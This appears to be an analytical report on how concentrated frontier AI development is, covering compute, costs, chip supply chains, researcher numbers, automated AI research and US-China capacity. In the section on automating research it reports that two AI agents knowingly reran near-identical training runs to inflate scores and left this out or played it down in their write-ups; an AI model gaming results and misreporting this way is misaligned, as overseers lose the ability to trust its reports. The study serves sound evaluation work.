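Small changes in these growth rates make a large difference to how quickly computing power concentrates. If the world's total grows 2.5-fold a year, two labs that quadruple their computing power each year would go from 20 to 80 percent of the total in about three years. They would need seven and a half years if they only tripled it annually. Spending is also an imperfect guide to computing power, because chip rental prices rose by about 30 percent in early 2026. At those prices, a lab that triples its budget gets only 2.3 times as many hours on the same chips.

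The supply of chips is the most certain limit on the two labs' growth. While they use a fifth of world compute, they can grow faster than the industry by taking over capacity that others are using. Once they use most of it, they can grow only as fast as the industry adds capacity. Epoch AI calculates that quadrupling their compute every year would then require capital spending to more than double annually, even allowing for better chips. Spending on AI chips and data centres was already heading for $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of gross world product. It could double a few more times only if AI made the whole economy grow much faster.

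Money could run short earlier. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the hyperscalers' capital spending for 2026 at nearly $700 billion and reported that even this would not meet demand. In June, Epoch AI projected that the five companies' capital spending would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, after which they would have to borrow or draw on reserves to keep spending at that pace. But Epoch AI's August case study of Anthropic, listed in *The finances of AI*, found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute.

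Rivals could also keep the two labs' share down. The parent companies of DeepMind and Meta's lab own large numbers of chips and can reserve more of them for their labs, and demand for open-weight models may take up other chips. If four or five labs grow quickly, together they use up the available compute sooner, but no two of them dominate.

A crash would end the rapid growth but would not necessarily spread compute more widely. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a collapse like those in the railway industry could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Companies with cash from other businesses, such as the hyperscalers, would be well placed to buy data centres cheaply.

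### What a frontier run costs

In 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected a single training run to cost close to $1 billion that year and up to $10 billion within the following two years, according to *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024). The highest known cost is well below that. As of July 2026, the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. Leading labs disclose too little about their newest models to rule out a billion-dollar run.

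These figures cover only the part of the hardware's life that a run uses up. Buying the roughly 29,000 H100 chips needed for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $0.7 billion to $1.4 billion. If the chips last four years, a 100-day run uses about 7 percent of their life, so its hardware cost is $50 million to $100 million. That lower cost applies to a company that already owns the chips and can give up 100 days of their use, while a newcomer has to find the full purchase price or somebody willing to rent them out.

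Renting the same chips would cost $100 million to $210 million at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, the range used in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). Those rates predate the price rise of early 2026. A run of this size also no longer matches the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that the training run for Grok 3, released in early 2025, was more than four times as large.

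The leaders' clusters cost far more. According to Epoch AI's latest figures, a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, with servers making up 60 percent of the total cost of ownership. At that rate, the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 would cost more than $70 billion to build. Few companies could pay that from their own funds, which is one reason OpenAI rents its computing power.

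Labs need so much hardware partly to serve customers and partly because final training runs use only a small part of their research compute. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, but only about 10 percent of it on the final training runs of models it released. To see whether this was typical, they used stock-market filings from two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. They estimated the computation behind each company's released models, priced it at market rental rates, and compared the result with the company's reported research spending.

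| Company | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (July 2024 to June 2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (October 2024 to September 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's higher figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost is uncertain. Without the Hailuo models, its share falls to about 12 percent. This is a lower bound because the research spending still includes work on those models.

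Labs spend most of the money on finding out what to train. An idea that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so researchers test it at several sizes. Labs also use compute to generate synthetic training data and to train models that they never release. A frontier lab has more of this work to do because nobody else has shown which approaches work.

These percentages are shares of spending. The final run's share of the actual computation is probably higher, because engineers tune it to keep every chip busy, while experiments leave chips idle between jobs and during debugging. But spending is the relevant measure for an organisation deciding whether it can afford to compete. If the final run is 10 to 23 percent of the research bill, a rented run of 10²⁶ FLOP implies roughly $0.5 billion to $2.2 billion in total research compute. A follower that knows what worked could skip some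 of the experiments. MiniMax's figure is consistent with this and Z.ai's is not, but three companies are too few to settle the question. Both also work at a far smaller scale than the leaders. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in a year as the two combined.

### Further up the supply chain

Even the hyperscalers depend on other companies for their chips. Akimitsu measured concentration at each stage of the supply chain and found that it rises steeply with distance from the finished model.

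| Stage | Largest suppliers | HHI | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure | Top three hold 63% | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Largest of three holds about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC holds about 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | ASML holds 100% | about 10,000 | 1 |

To make an AI chip, factories use lithography machines to project circuit patterns onto a silicon wafer with light, layer by layer. Shorter wavelengths can draw finer lines, which allows more transistors in the same area. The most advanced chips need extreme-ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. About 92 percent of the most advanced manufacturing of logic chips, the ones that do the arithmetic, takes place in Taiwan.

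A logic chip can only work as fast as it receives data. A large model has hundreds of billions of parameters, and fetching them from ordinary memory would leave the processor idle most of the time. High-bandwidth memory solves this by stacking memory chips and placing the stacks right beside the processor. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it.

Advanced packaging joins the processor and its memory stacks on a shared base with thousands of very fine connections, because ordinary wiring on a circuit board would be too slow. The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates this step and is also the leading manufacturer of the processors. Server makers then assemble the packaged chips into machines, and cloud companies house, power, cool and connect the machines and rent out time on them.

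The cloud infrastructure index is the least suited to judging who could build AGI. It measures revenue from all kinds of cloud services, including ordinary websites and databases, and leaves out compute that companies use themselves. Meta owns more than a tenth of the world's AI compute but is not counted because it has no cloud division. Figures for chip supply also depend on the measure. Akimitsu puts the largest supplier's share of AI accelerators at about 86 percent, whereas Epoch AI's estimates imply that Nvidia had supplied about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's total includes the chips that Google and Amazon make for their own data centres.

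A highly concentrated input is not necessarily scarce. ASML has a complete monopoly, but Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that AI chip production in 2025 was limited by packaging and high-bandwidth memory, not by the logic chips that ASML's machines help to make. Such bottlenecks can ease as suppliers expand. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, reports that investment further up the supply chain is rising in response to tight supplies of chips and memory. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, doubled the computing power of its shipments in one quarter.

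A dominant supplier can pressure its customers by raising its price or refusing to sell. Akimitsu shows that the effect of a higher price depends on the input's share of the product's cost. If the input is 1 percent of the cost, doubling its price raises the total by only about 1 percent. The metal gallium is such an input for chips. Its price hardly matters, but a factory that cannot get any has to stop. Akimitsu concludes that the main threat from most chokepoints is the loss of supply. Memory is an exception, since by May 2026 it accounted for 63 percent of the component cost of AI chips. A 10 percent rise in its price adds about 6 percent to that cost, so the three memory makers can also exert some pressure by raising prices.

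### Could a supplier stop a lab?

Some writers conclude from this dependence that AGI will come from an ecosystem of companies, with no single firm in control. A lab needs chips that it cannot make, data centres that it mostly does not own and more capital than it has. As its models grow, it must keep asking its partners for more, and each partner can refuse or attach conditions. The lab also needs customers, and serving them takes compute that it could otherwise use to improve its models. If this is right, a list of labs overstates how many organisations could build AGI independently, and the head of a lab has much less freedom than people might assume.

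Labs do depend on their suppliers, but a supplier has a veto only if it can cut off one particular lab, the lab cannot replace what it loses, and the supplier is willing to give up the business. These conditions hold to different degrees along the supply chain.

Cloud companies can cut off a particular customer. In the short run the damage could be severe, because spare capacity is scarce and a lab cannot build its own data centres in a few months. Anthropic is especially exposed to Amazon, whose Trainium2 chips probably made up about half of Anthropic's capacity, measured by power, at the end of 2025. But Amazon also depends on Anthropic. By Epoch AI's rough calculation, Anthropic was using more than half of all Trainium2 capacity, and Amazon had no other outside customer of that size. Cutting Anthropic off would have left Amazon with many idle chips.

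Other cloud companies would also be eager for the business. OpenAI relied mainly on Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave in 2025, added Google that year, and signed with Amazon in February 2026. Anthropic rents from Amazon, CoreWeave, Google and SpaceX, even though Google and SpaceX have frontier labs that compete with it. A refusal by one cloud company is therefore more likely to delay a lab than to stop it.

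A cloud partner's influence over a lab has become fully visible only once, in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and at the time its main supplier of compute, offered to hire Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. He was back in charge within days. Microsoft's support helped overturn the decision of the board, which had formal authority over the lab. Microsoft wanted the work to continue, as suppliers with a large stake in a customer's success usually do.

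ASML and TSMC are much harder to replace, but they would struggle to block a particular lab. ASML sells machines to chipmakers such as TSMC, which make processors for designers such as Nvidia, which sell them to clouds, and a cloud can move chips from one customer to another. Either company could slow the whole industry, but to stop only OpenAI, it would need the cooperation of nearly everyone further down the chain. Existing chips would also keep running if new supply stopped, so a lab that already had enough compute for its next model could continue, though it could not grow.

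Investors have the most influence over labs that spend far more than they earn. Axios, citing Bloomberg, reported in April 2026 that OpenAI's heavy spending on compute had reduced demand for its shares, while Anthropic had gained a reputation for discipline. Investors' influence shrinks as a lab's revenue grows. By May, Anthropic's sales were reportedly approaching an annual rate of $45 billion, compared with an annual rate of nearly $40 billion for its compute spending in the third quarter. It has other costs and still needs outside money to expand quickly. An investor who withheld that money could slow its growth, but customers would still be paying for much of the compute it already used.

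The need to serve customers is also a weaker restraint than has been argued. OpenAI used about half of its compute to run finished models in 2025, which left less for research that year. But sales from those models help pay for the next data centre. In the same year, Anthropic spent most of its compute budget on research and training while its revenue grew about tenfold.

Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI don't depend on an outside cloud company. Their parent companies own large amounts of compute, so it is mainly the parent that decides whether to continue or stop. OpenAI and Anthropic are moving toward owning their compute. Klein describes the labs as "becoming hyperscalers", and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026. When a lab buys chips directly, a cloud company no longer controls them, but the lab becomes more dependent on chip suppliers and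 on whoever finances the purchase.

A joint refusal by all five hyperscalers to rent to a lab would be far more powerful, because the lab would have to find chips among the other 29 percent of the world's compute, most of which is already in use. The five have little reason to agree to this themselves, since each would gain by taking the lab's business while the others refused. The American government has authority over all five and could remove that incentive by ordering them all to refuse.

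## How many people have the skills?

A company with enough chips still needs people who can use them to build a frontier model. Estimates of how many such people exist range from fewer than 150 to hundreds of thousands. Three executives gave the best-known figures in interviews, and none of them cited a count.

### The estimates

Naveen Rao ran AI at the data company Databricks, which had bought his start-up MosaicML for $1.3 billion in 2023. In The Verge's *The AI talent wars are just getting started* (2024), the interviewer suggested that fewer than 1,000 researchers were capable of building one, and Rao answered "Yeah". He meant researchers whose ideas can change a whole product, and he compared finding a top one to looking for the basketball star LeBron James. He treated the engineers who build and manage the computing infrastructure as a separate, growing group.

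David Luan gave more specific numbers in August 2025, when he was head of Amazon's AGI lab. He had earlier led research and engineering at OpenAI while it built GPT-2 and GPT-3. Heath (2025), in *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*, asked him how many people in the world know what they are doing, and Luan said he would trust probably fewer than 150 with a giant compute budget to plan and train an entire frontier model. He thought another 500 or so would be extremely valuable on a team that already had enough of those 150, and he put the total at probably less than 1,000. The figure of 150 is Luan's opinion of whom he would trust, and the number of people who actually control that much compute could be higher or lower.

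Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a far larger number the same month. *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet* (Ma, 2025) reports his answer when CNBC asked about the very small group of people whom technology companies were competing to hire. He said the companies were betting that a "medium-sized handful of people" could find the remaining ideas needed for superintelligence. But he thought OpenAI could probably find many thousands of people able to do this kind of work, and that tens or hundreds of thousands existed.

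| Estimate | Figure | Whom it counts | Whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao, December 2024 | Under 1,000 | Researchers who can build a new frontier model | Infrastructure engineers |
| Luan, August 2025 | Under 150 | People he would trust to direct a frontier training effort | Strong specialists who need such a person beside them |
| Luan, August 2025 | Under 1,000 | The 150 plus the valuable contributors around them | Talented people without the experience |
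| Altman, August 2025 | Tens or hundreds of thousands | People capable of finding the missing ideas | Few, since no experience is required |

Most of the gap comes from counting experience in one case and ability in the other. Similarly, a country may have a few thousand airline captains and millions of people who could have become captains. Luan and Altman were also describing different jobs. A mathematician who might find a better training algorithm without knowing how to run it on 30,000 chips would count for Altman but not for Luan.

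All three men were also competing for staff. Databricks was raising $10 billion, nearly all of it to buy shares from employees, and Rao had to justify that. Luan had joined Amazon through a deal that brought over much of his start-up's technical team, and he called the prices paid for such people "totally rational". Meta was making offers to Altman's employees, so it suited him to suggest that the stars had many possible replacements. The three men's estimates are accurate to within an order of magnitude at best.

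Even so, Luan's number gives a rough limit on how many organisations could compete at once. He said that a frontier team is better off with ten of the best people than with 100 middling ones. If each lab needs ten of the 150, there are enough for at most 15 labs, or five if each needs 30. That range is close to the earlier counts, including the 12 organisations that had trained a model above 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025. The real limit is probably towards the lower end, because the best people tend to cluster in a few places. In the short run, a new lab can get them only by hiring them away from an existing one, as the start-ups founded by former lab staff have done.

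### Headcounts, degrees and pay

Staff numbers are a poor measure of frontier skill. *How Amazon Built a Key AI Team* reports that when Amazon formed its artificial general intelligence group, about 8,000 of the group's members came from the team behind its voice assistant, Alexa. Several dozen more came from Luan's start-up, Adept. Luan puts the global total of people with frontier skills at 1,000, so nearly all of those 8,000 must fall outside it. His AGI lab inside Amazon was much smaller. In *Amazon opens new AI lab in San Francisco*, he advertised for "a few dozen" people.

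New labs show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Reflection AI has about 320 employees, but the forecasting service FutureSearch identified only a small group of senior researchers there who came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. FutureSearch relied on public profiles, so its count will miss some.

Author lists are misleading in the same way. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 has 31 authors, while Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 has more than 3,000. The longer list includes people who worked on data, safety testing, chips and products as well as training. It gives an upper limit on the number of contributors to one model, but doesn't show how many of them could direct the next one. The shorter list is closer to the size of team Luan had in mind, but GPT-3 was also a much simpler project.

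Data on degrees fit Altman's view better. According to the Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report*, American universities awarded 205 doctorates in artificial intelligence and 1,484 in computer science in 2022. Together that is 1,689 people, more than Luan's total for the whole world. Five years at that rate would produce about 8,400, not counting mathematicians, physicists or anyone trained abroad. Not all of them could do frontier research, but a doctorate isn't essential, since OpenAI has hired some researchers straight from high school. So it is believable that tens of thousands of people have the ability. An estimate of hundreds of thousands would require counting a broad range of fields and degrees as preparation for the work.

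Employers' demand for AI skills has grown faster than the supply of graduates. From 2015 to 2022, US job postings for AI software skills grew by an average of 31.7 percent a year, while doctorates relevant to AI software grew by 2.9 percent a year. The Council of Economic Advisers warns that the two measures are not directly comparable. Postings come from ordinary companies that want to use AI as well as labs that build it, so the mismatch shows a tight market for AI skills in general but may be poor evidence about the market for the most skilled people.

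Pay at the top suggests a much more severe shortage. Epoch AI puts the pay of a junior research scientist at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Altman claimed that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million and even larger annual compensation, and Ma mentions a report of one offer above $1 billion. A $100 million bonus is about 285 times the $350,000 salary. Companies would have no reason to pay that much if hundreds of thousands of people could do the job equally well.

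But high pay can also arise when many people could do the job and a few would do it slightly better. With OpenAI's planned compute budget of about $50 billion for 2026, a researcher who made the compute 1 percent more productive would be worth $500 million a year to the company, even if the next candidate could have achieved half as much. Rao described a former colleague, now at OpenAI, who wrote code that every answer from its models runs through, and imagined the company realising that this person had saved it $4 billion. Enormous offers are therefore good evidence that labs think small differences in skill matter when compute budgets are huge, but weaker evidence that only a few hundred people could build a frontier model. Altman offered a less flattering explanation, that some companies had decided to chase "a few shiny names".

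The time it takes to train a newcomer helps explain the gap between the low and high estimates. Luan told Heath that some of the best people in the field had started only three or four years earlier. He said that someone who asks four or five questions in AI research will reach a problem that nobody has solved, and can become the world expert on it. His advertisement invited applicants from physics, mathematics and quantitative finance, whatever their experience.

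So ability is fairly common, and the number of experienced people depends on how many newcomers the labs can train. Luan wanted newcomers to work alongside a few people who had learned from earlier training runs. Suppose each of his 150 trains two newcomers every four years and nobody leaves. The group then triples every four years, to 450 after four years and 1,350 after eight. That is faster than most professions grow, but slower than the growth in compute at leading labs, which has been tripling or quadrupling every year.

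### Which skills are scarce

One scarce skill is running very large training jobs. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP keeps about 29,000 chips working together for 100 days. Chips and cables fail, and one faulty machine can hold up the rest or corrupt the calculation without being noticed. The staff must split the model across the chips so that few sit idle and save copies of it often enough to recover from a failure. If its predictions suddenly get worse, they must decide whether to wait for them to recover or go back to an earlier copy. Hardly anyone outside a well-funded lab gets to practise this, because it costs tens of millions of dollars. But Rao expected the supply of infrastructure engineers to grow, and many of their skills carry over from running other large computer systems.

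Judging experiments is harder to teach. A result from a small model may not carry over to a large one, so researchers have to decide which ideas are worth testing at larger scale, whether a disappointing result means a bad idea or a bad test, and when to stop. They learn this by making these judgments and seeing how they turn out. Researchers in a leading lab can do so every week, but a university researcher without the compute may never learn whether an idea would have worked at scale.

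Luan added a third skill, understanding how the whole recipe fits together. In ordinary software, he explained, one engineer can make the "save" button work while another handles storage, without either knowing much about the other's work. A frontier model is a single product, so choices made in pretraining affect what reinforcement learning can do later, and both affect how fast the finished model runs. These effects can be unpredictable, and adding people makes this worse, so he expected the number of people with real influence over the best-funded projects to stay limited even as the field grew. He also described a frontier lab's job as building a factory that repeatedly produces better models, and he counted only the people who can design that factory, which takes more than having worked in one.

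Much of this knowledge stays inside the labs because they publish little about their largest models and even less about what failed. Knowing about a failed experiment can save another team months. People who change jobs take some of the knowledge with them.

Experience also goes out of date. Luan argued that every change of recipe gives newcomers an opening, because methods tuned for the old recipe hold incumbents back. When models moved from text alone to text and images, labs had to discard many of their earlier optimisations, and he thought this helped Google's Gemini catch up. The arrival of reasoning models gave DeepSeek a similar chance. Luan hoped that agents would do the same for Amazon, and thought his team was less than a year from a breakthrough. When he left in 2026, he wrote in a departure post, reported by GeekWire, that Amazon's Nova Act had topped a leaderboard for web agents.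 Amazon had not joined the three leaders by then. Even if a change of recipe makes experience with the old one less valuable, newcomers still need enough compute and good judgement to find the new one.

### Can AI do the research?

If AI can do the work of these people, their number matters much less. AI already does much of the programming. Clark (2026) writes in *Automating AI Research* that the vast majority of people he meets at frontier labs now code entirely through AI systems, and increasingly have them write and check the tests too. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells such systems, but few people in the industry would dispute the general picture. AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) had expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

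How much faster coding speeds up research depends on how far extra code can make up for a shortage of everything else. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, represents this with a standard formula from economics:

U = [β g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

U is the researcher's overall speed-up, β is the share of time spent coding before AI, and g is how many times faster coding has become. σ measures how easily code can substitute for other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. When σ is near zero, research needs the two in fixed proportions, so extra code is useless without extra judgement. When σ is above 1, a researcher can make up for a lack of judgement by trying more things. METR does not know which value of σ fits AI research, so it tests a range.

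Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding.

| Substitution (σ) | Research speed-up if coding is 10 times faster | Research speed-up if coding takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 4 |
| 2 | 5.5 | No limit |

If coding is a poor substitute for judgement, even instant coding only doubles or quadruples the pace, and the people who supply the judgement remain the bottleneck. Those people soon stop mattering if coding is a good substitute.

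AI speed-ups have been measured mainly on tasks with a clear score. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The gain over working without AI should be larger, since the comparison group also used AI. But the task had an obvious goal, so the study didn't measure how much AI helps with choosing goals, which is much of a research leader's job.

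Two studies from 2026 tested that part of the job by giving agents a whole research project. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 of credit for using the model, further credit for chips, and full internet access. It had to produce a paper good enough for a top conference, which the original authors then reviewed. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues call this a "shadow evaluation" and prefer it to anonymous peer review, partly because peer review is erratic. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, it found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected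 on a second try.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6 overall, both clear rejections. The agents proposed directions much like those of the human authors, then dismissed them based on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults the human reviewers later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both runs ended with more than half of the model budget unspent. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software, failed in nearly all the same ways.

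The sample is only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have favoured their own approach. Those biases could get a borderline paper rejected, but they are less likely to explain scores this low or the failure to use the available budget.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test judged by measured performance instead of by reviewers. Epoch AI asked two AI agents, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Their results were compared with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method recently published by human researchers in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen that method, and each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

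On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain. But its method slowed training, and the figure was 15 percent when Epoch AI compared results after similar amounts of time. Even that gain seems to have come from copying techniques Sol already had access to. Fable 5 produced no improvement. Both agents also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Sol's write-up omitted the repeats, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing.

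Newer models came out before Epoch AI finished. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the human method, which it had probably seen in training. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it, but stopped after several bad results. So even familiarity with the method was not enough to match the original, which suggests that carrying out an idea is still difficult, as well as coming up with one.

The test was also tiny compared with a frontier lab's work. The 10²⁶ FLOP run described above uses about 70 million chip-hours, more than 20,000 times as many as each agent had. The test therefore covered invention at small scale, but not the ability to predict which inventions will still work at large scale. The agents in both studies fell short mainly in judging experiments, one of the skills that make Luan's 150 valuable.

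These results may soon be out of date, because the main tests used models that their developers have already replaced. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in November that such abilities were also getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). But the newest models still fall short on some everyday work. Hong tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

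### What the labs and forecasters report

On 30 November 2026, Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* reported that the lab was attributing Gemini's advances to AI helping to develop its successors, and that agents already controlled part of the compute used for the next generations. DeepMind can observe its own researchers directly, but it also has a commercial interest in impressing customers and investors. Controlling some of the compute also does not show that the agents choose research directions well.

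Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expected AI to take over far more of the work. In their April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, AI takes over AI research during 2027. Their forecast relied largely on the trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. That trend comes mainly from software tasks with a clear measure of success, whereas the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could do the engineering but failed on judgement. But forecasters have underestimated AI progress before, so anyone planning several years ahead should allow for automated researchers.

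### Would automation mean more actors or fewer?

Automated researchers could increase the number of capable actors by removing the need to hire rare people. The government imagined earlier, with $50 billion and no experienced researchers, could buy chips and run thousands of copies of an AI researcher, as could an oil company or a cloud provider. The limit of five to 15 labs implied by Luan's figure would disappear. Partial automation would have some of the same effect. In a reply to a reader of his newsletter, Import AI, Clark argued that even if AI improves at engineering but not at research, it should lead to companies that move faster and need less labour.

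This depends on newcomers being able to get an AI system that can do the research. A lab that built one might keep it for its own use, sell it only to approved customers or forbid its use for training rival models. Open-weight versions would remove those controls, but they would come later. Newcomers would also need to know whether to trust the results. Epoch AI's staff caught the inflated scores in their test because they knew how to check them. An organisation with no experts could spend a billion dollars on an idea that had worked only by chance.

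Automation could also help those with the most compute to pull away. At present a lab with ten times as many chips as its rival does not have ten times as many good researchers. Once researchers are programs, it can. Suppose a lab's research output is proportional to the square root of its experiment compute multiplied by its number of researchers:

output ∝ √(compute × researchers)

Suppose a lab's research output is the square root of the product of its researchers and its compute. If two labs have 100 researchers each and one has ten times the compute, that lab produces √10, or about 3.2 times, as much research. If AI then does all the research and each lab runs copies in proportion to its compute, the lab with more compute also has ten times the researchers, so it produces √(10 × 10), or ten times, as much. Its lead has roughly tripled, although the ratio of compute has not changed. The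 lead also grows under any other formula in which both inputs matter. Epoch AI makes the same argument without the formula. In April 2026, it judged the gains from labs using their best models on their own research to be "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", and expected that to change within a few years.

The leader would also have the best model first, and could use it to design the next one while its rivals worked with older or weaker models. The size of this advantage depends on how much adding researchers helps when compute for experiments is limited. A million brilliant researchers sharing the same chips may spend most of their time waiting for results. Ho and Whitfill find that the debate over how far automated researchers would speed up progress relies on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and they recommend experiments to get better evidence. If compute for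 experiments turns out to be the main limit, automation will add less to the leader's advantage, but the lab with the most chips will still be ahead.

The two effects can happen together. Cheap AI researchers would help more organisations reproduce a leading model a year or two after its release. The leaders' larger stock of chips would help them build the next system first, so fewer organisations could compete to build the best model.

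Partial automation, the stage the labs are at now, probably favours the leaders more clearly. When agents do the engineering and people supply the judgement, each experienced researcher can direct far more work and becomes more valuable. The labs that already employ most of these researchers benefit first. A newcomer with plenty of chips and agents would still have to recruit from the same small group.

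## Which countries could do it?

The companies with the chips and the experienced researchers answer to very few governments. Akimitsu measured the concentration of frontier models by developer and by the developer's country, using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). The HHI stayed near 500 by developer but rose by country from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026, which is equivalent to going from 3.4 countries with equal shares to 1.8.

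The 2026 figure covers only the 23 models released by July. If each model belongs to a single country, an index of 5,539 means that one country released 16 models, another released six and a third released one. Moving two models from the first country to the second would lower the index to about 4,930, so 2025, the last complete year, is a safer guide. Chinese organisations released 79 of that year's 164 models, American organisations 68 and everyone else 17. That puts the index between 4,040 and 4,150, equivalent to about 2.4 countries with equal shares, so concentration was already rising before 2026.

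### Two leading countries, in either order

Counting only large models reverses the order of the two countries. Of the 33 models that Epoch AI judged to be above 10²⁵ FLOP in mid-2025, American developers trained 26, Chinese developers four, Mistral of France two and Saudi Aramco one. The country-level HHI for that list is 6,400, equivalent to 1.6 countries with equal shares.

Other measures also show little capacity outside the United States and China. Poleg, in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, adds up the estimated training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models and finds that these two countries account for nearly all of it. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, cite an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. According to the index, the two countries have about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier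 AI and all 50 of the top-ranked models.

In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 percent of the activity on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models. American developers' models accounted for 33 percent. These figures exclude people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly.

The two countries' releases also differ in capability. In July 2026, British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3, a new open-weight model from China's Moonshot AI, on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into completely. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. The test covered only hacking, and the evaluators had switched off some of the American models' safeguards.

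### How much compute China can use

Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about a million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI, this was less than any one of the top American hyperscalers owned, and the share had been falling. The figure excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to include everything.

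| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is about 14 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had sold. A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on the work that China's AI industry does, such as training models and serving users, also came to about 2.8 million. The match is encouraging, but both methods rely on guesses at key points, so it could be a coincidence. The estimates are also fragile. News of a single alleged scheme to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips raised the smuggling estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

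By October 2026 the total had grown to 4.6 million, according to a study by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The study projected 8.8 million in 2027, about 65 percent of it from American-designed chips, the Russian-language outlet ServerNews reported in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). If the 4.6 million figure and the earlier estimate are both right, China's compute grew by about two-thirds in less than a year. The world total probably more than doubled in that time, so China's share would have shrunk.

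Individual sites show the same gap. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied satellite images of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of China's largest AI data centres. They used the type, size and number of cooling units to work out how much heat the units could remove, and therefore how much power the computers could draw. They then estimated which chips were inside from Huawei's sales figures, and put the site's computing capacity at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times that capacity.

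China's main shortage is of chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the country's data-centre capacity at over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States. The United States therefore has a little over twice China's data-centre capacity, a far smaller gap than the one in AI chips.

### How China keeps up in releases

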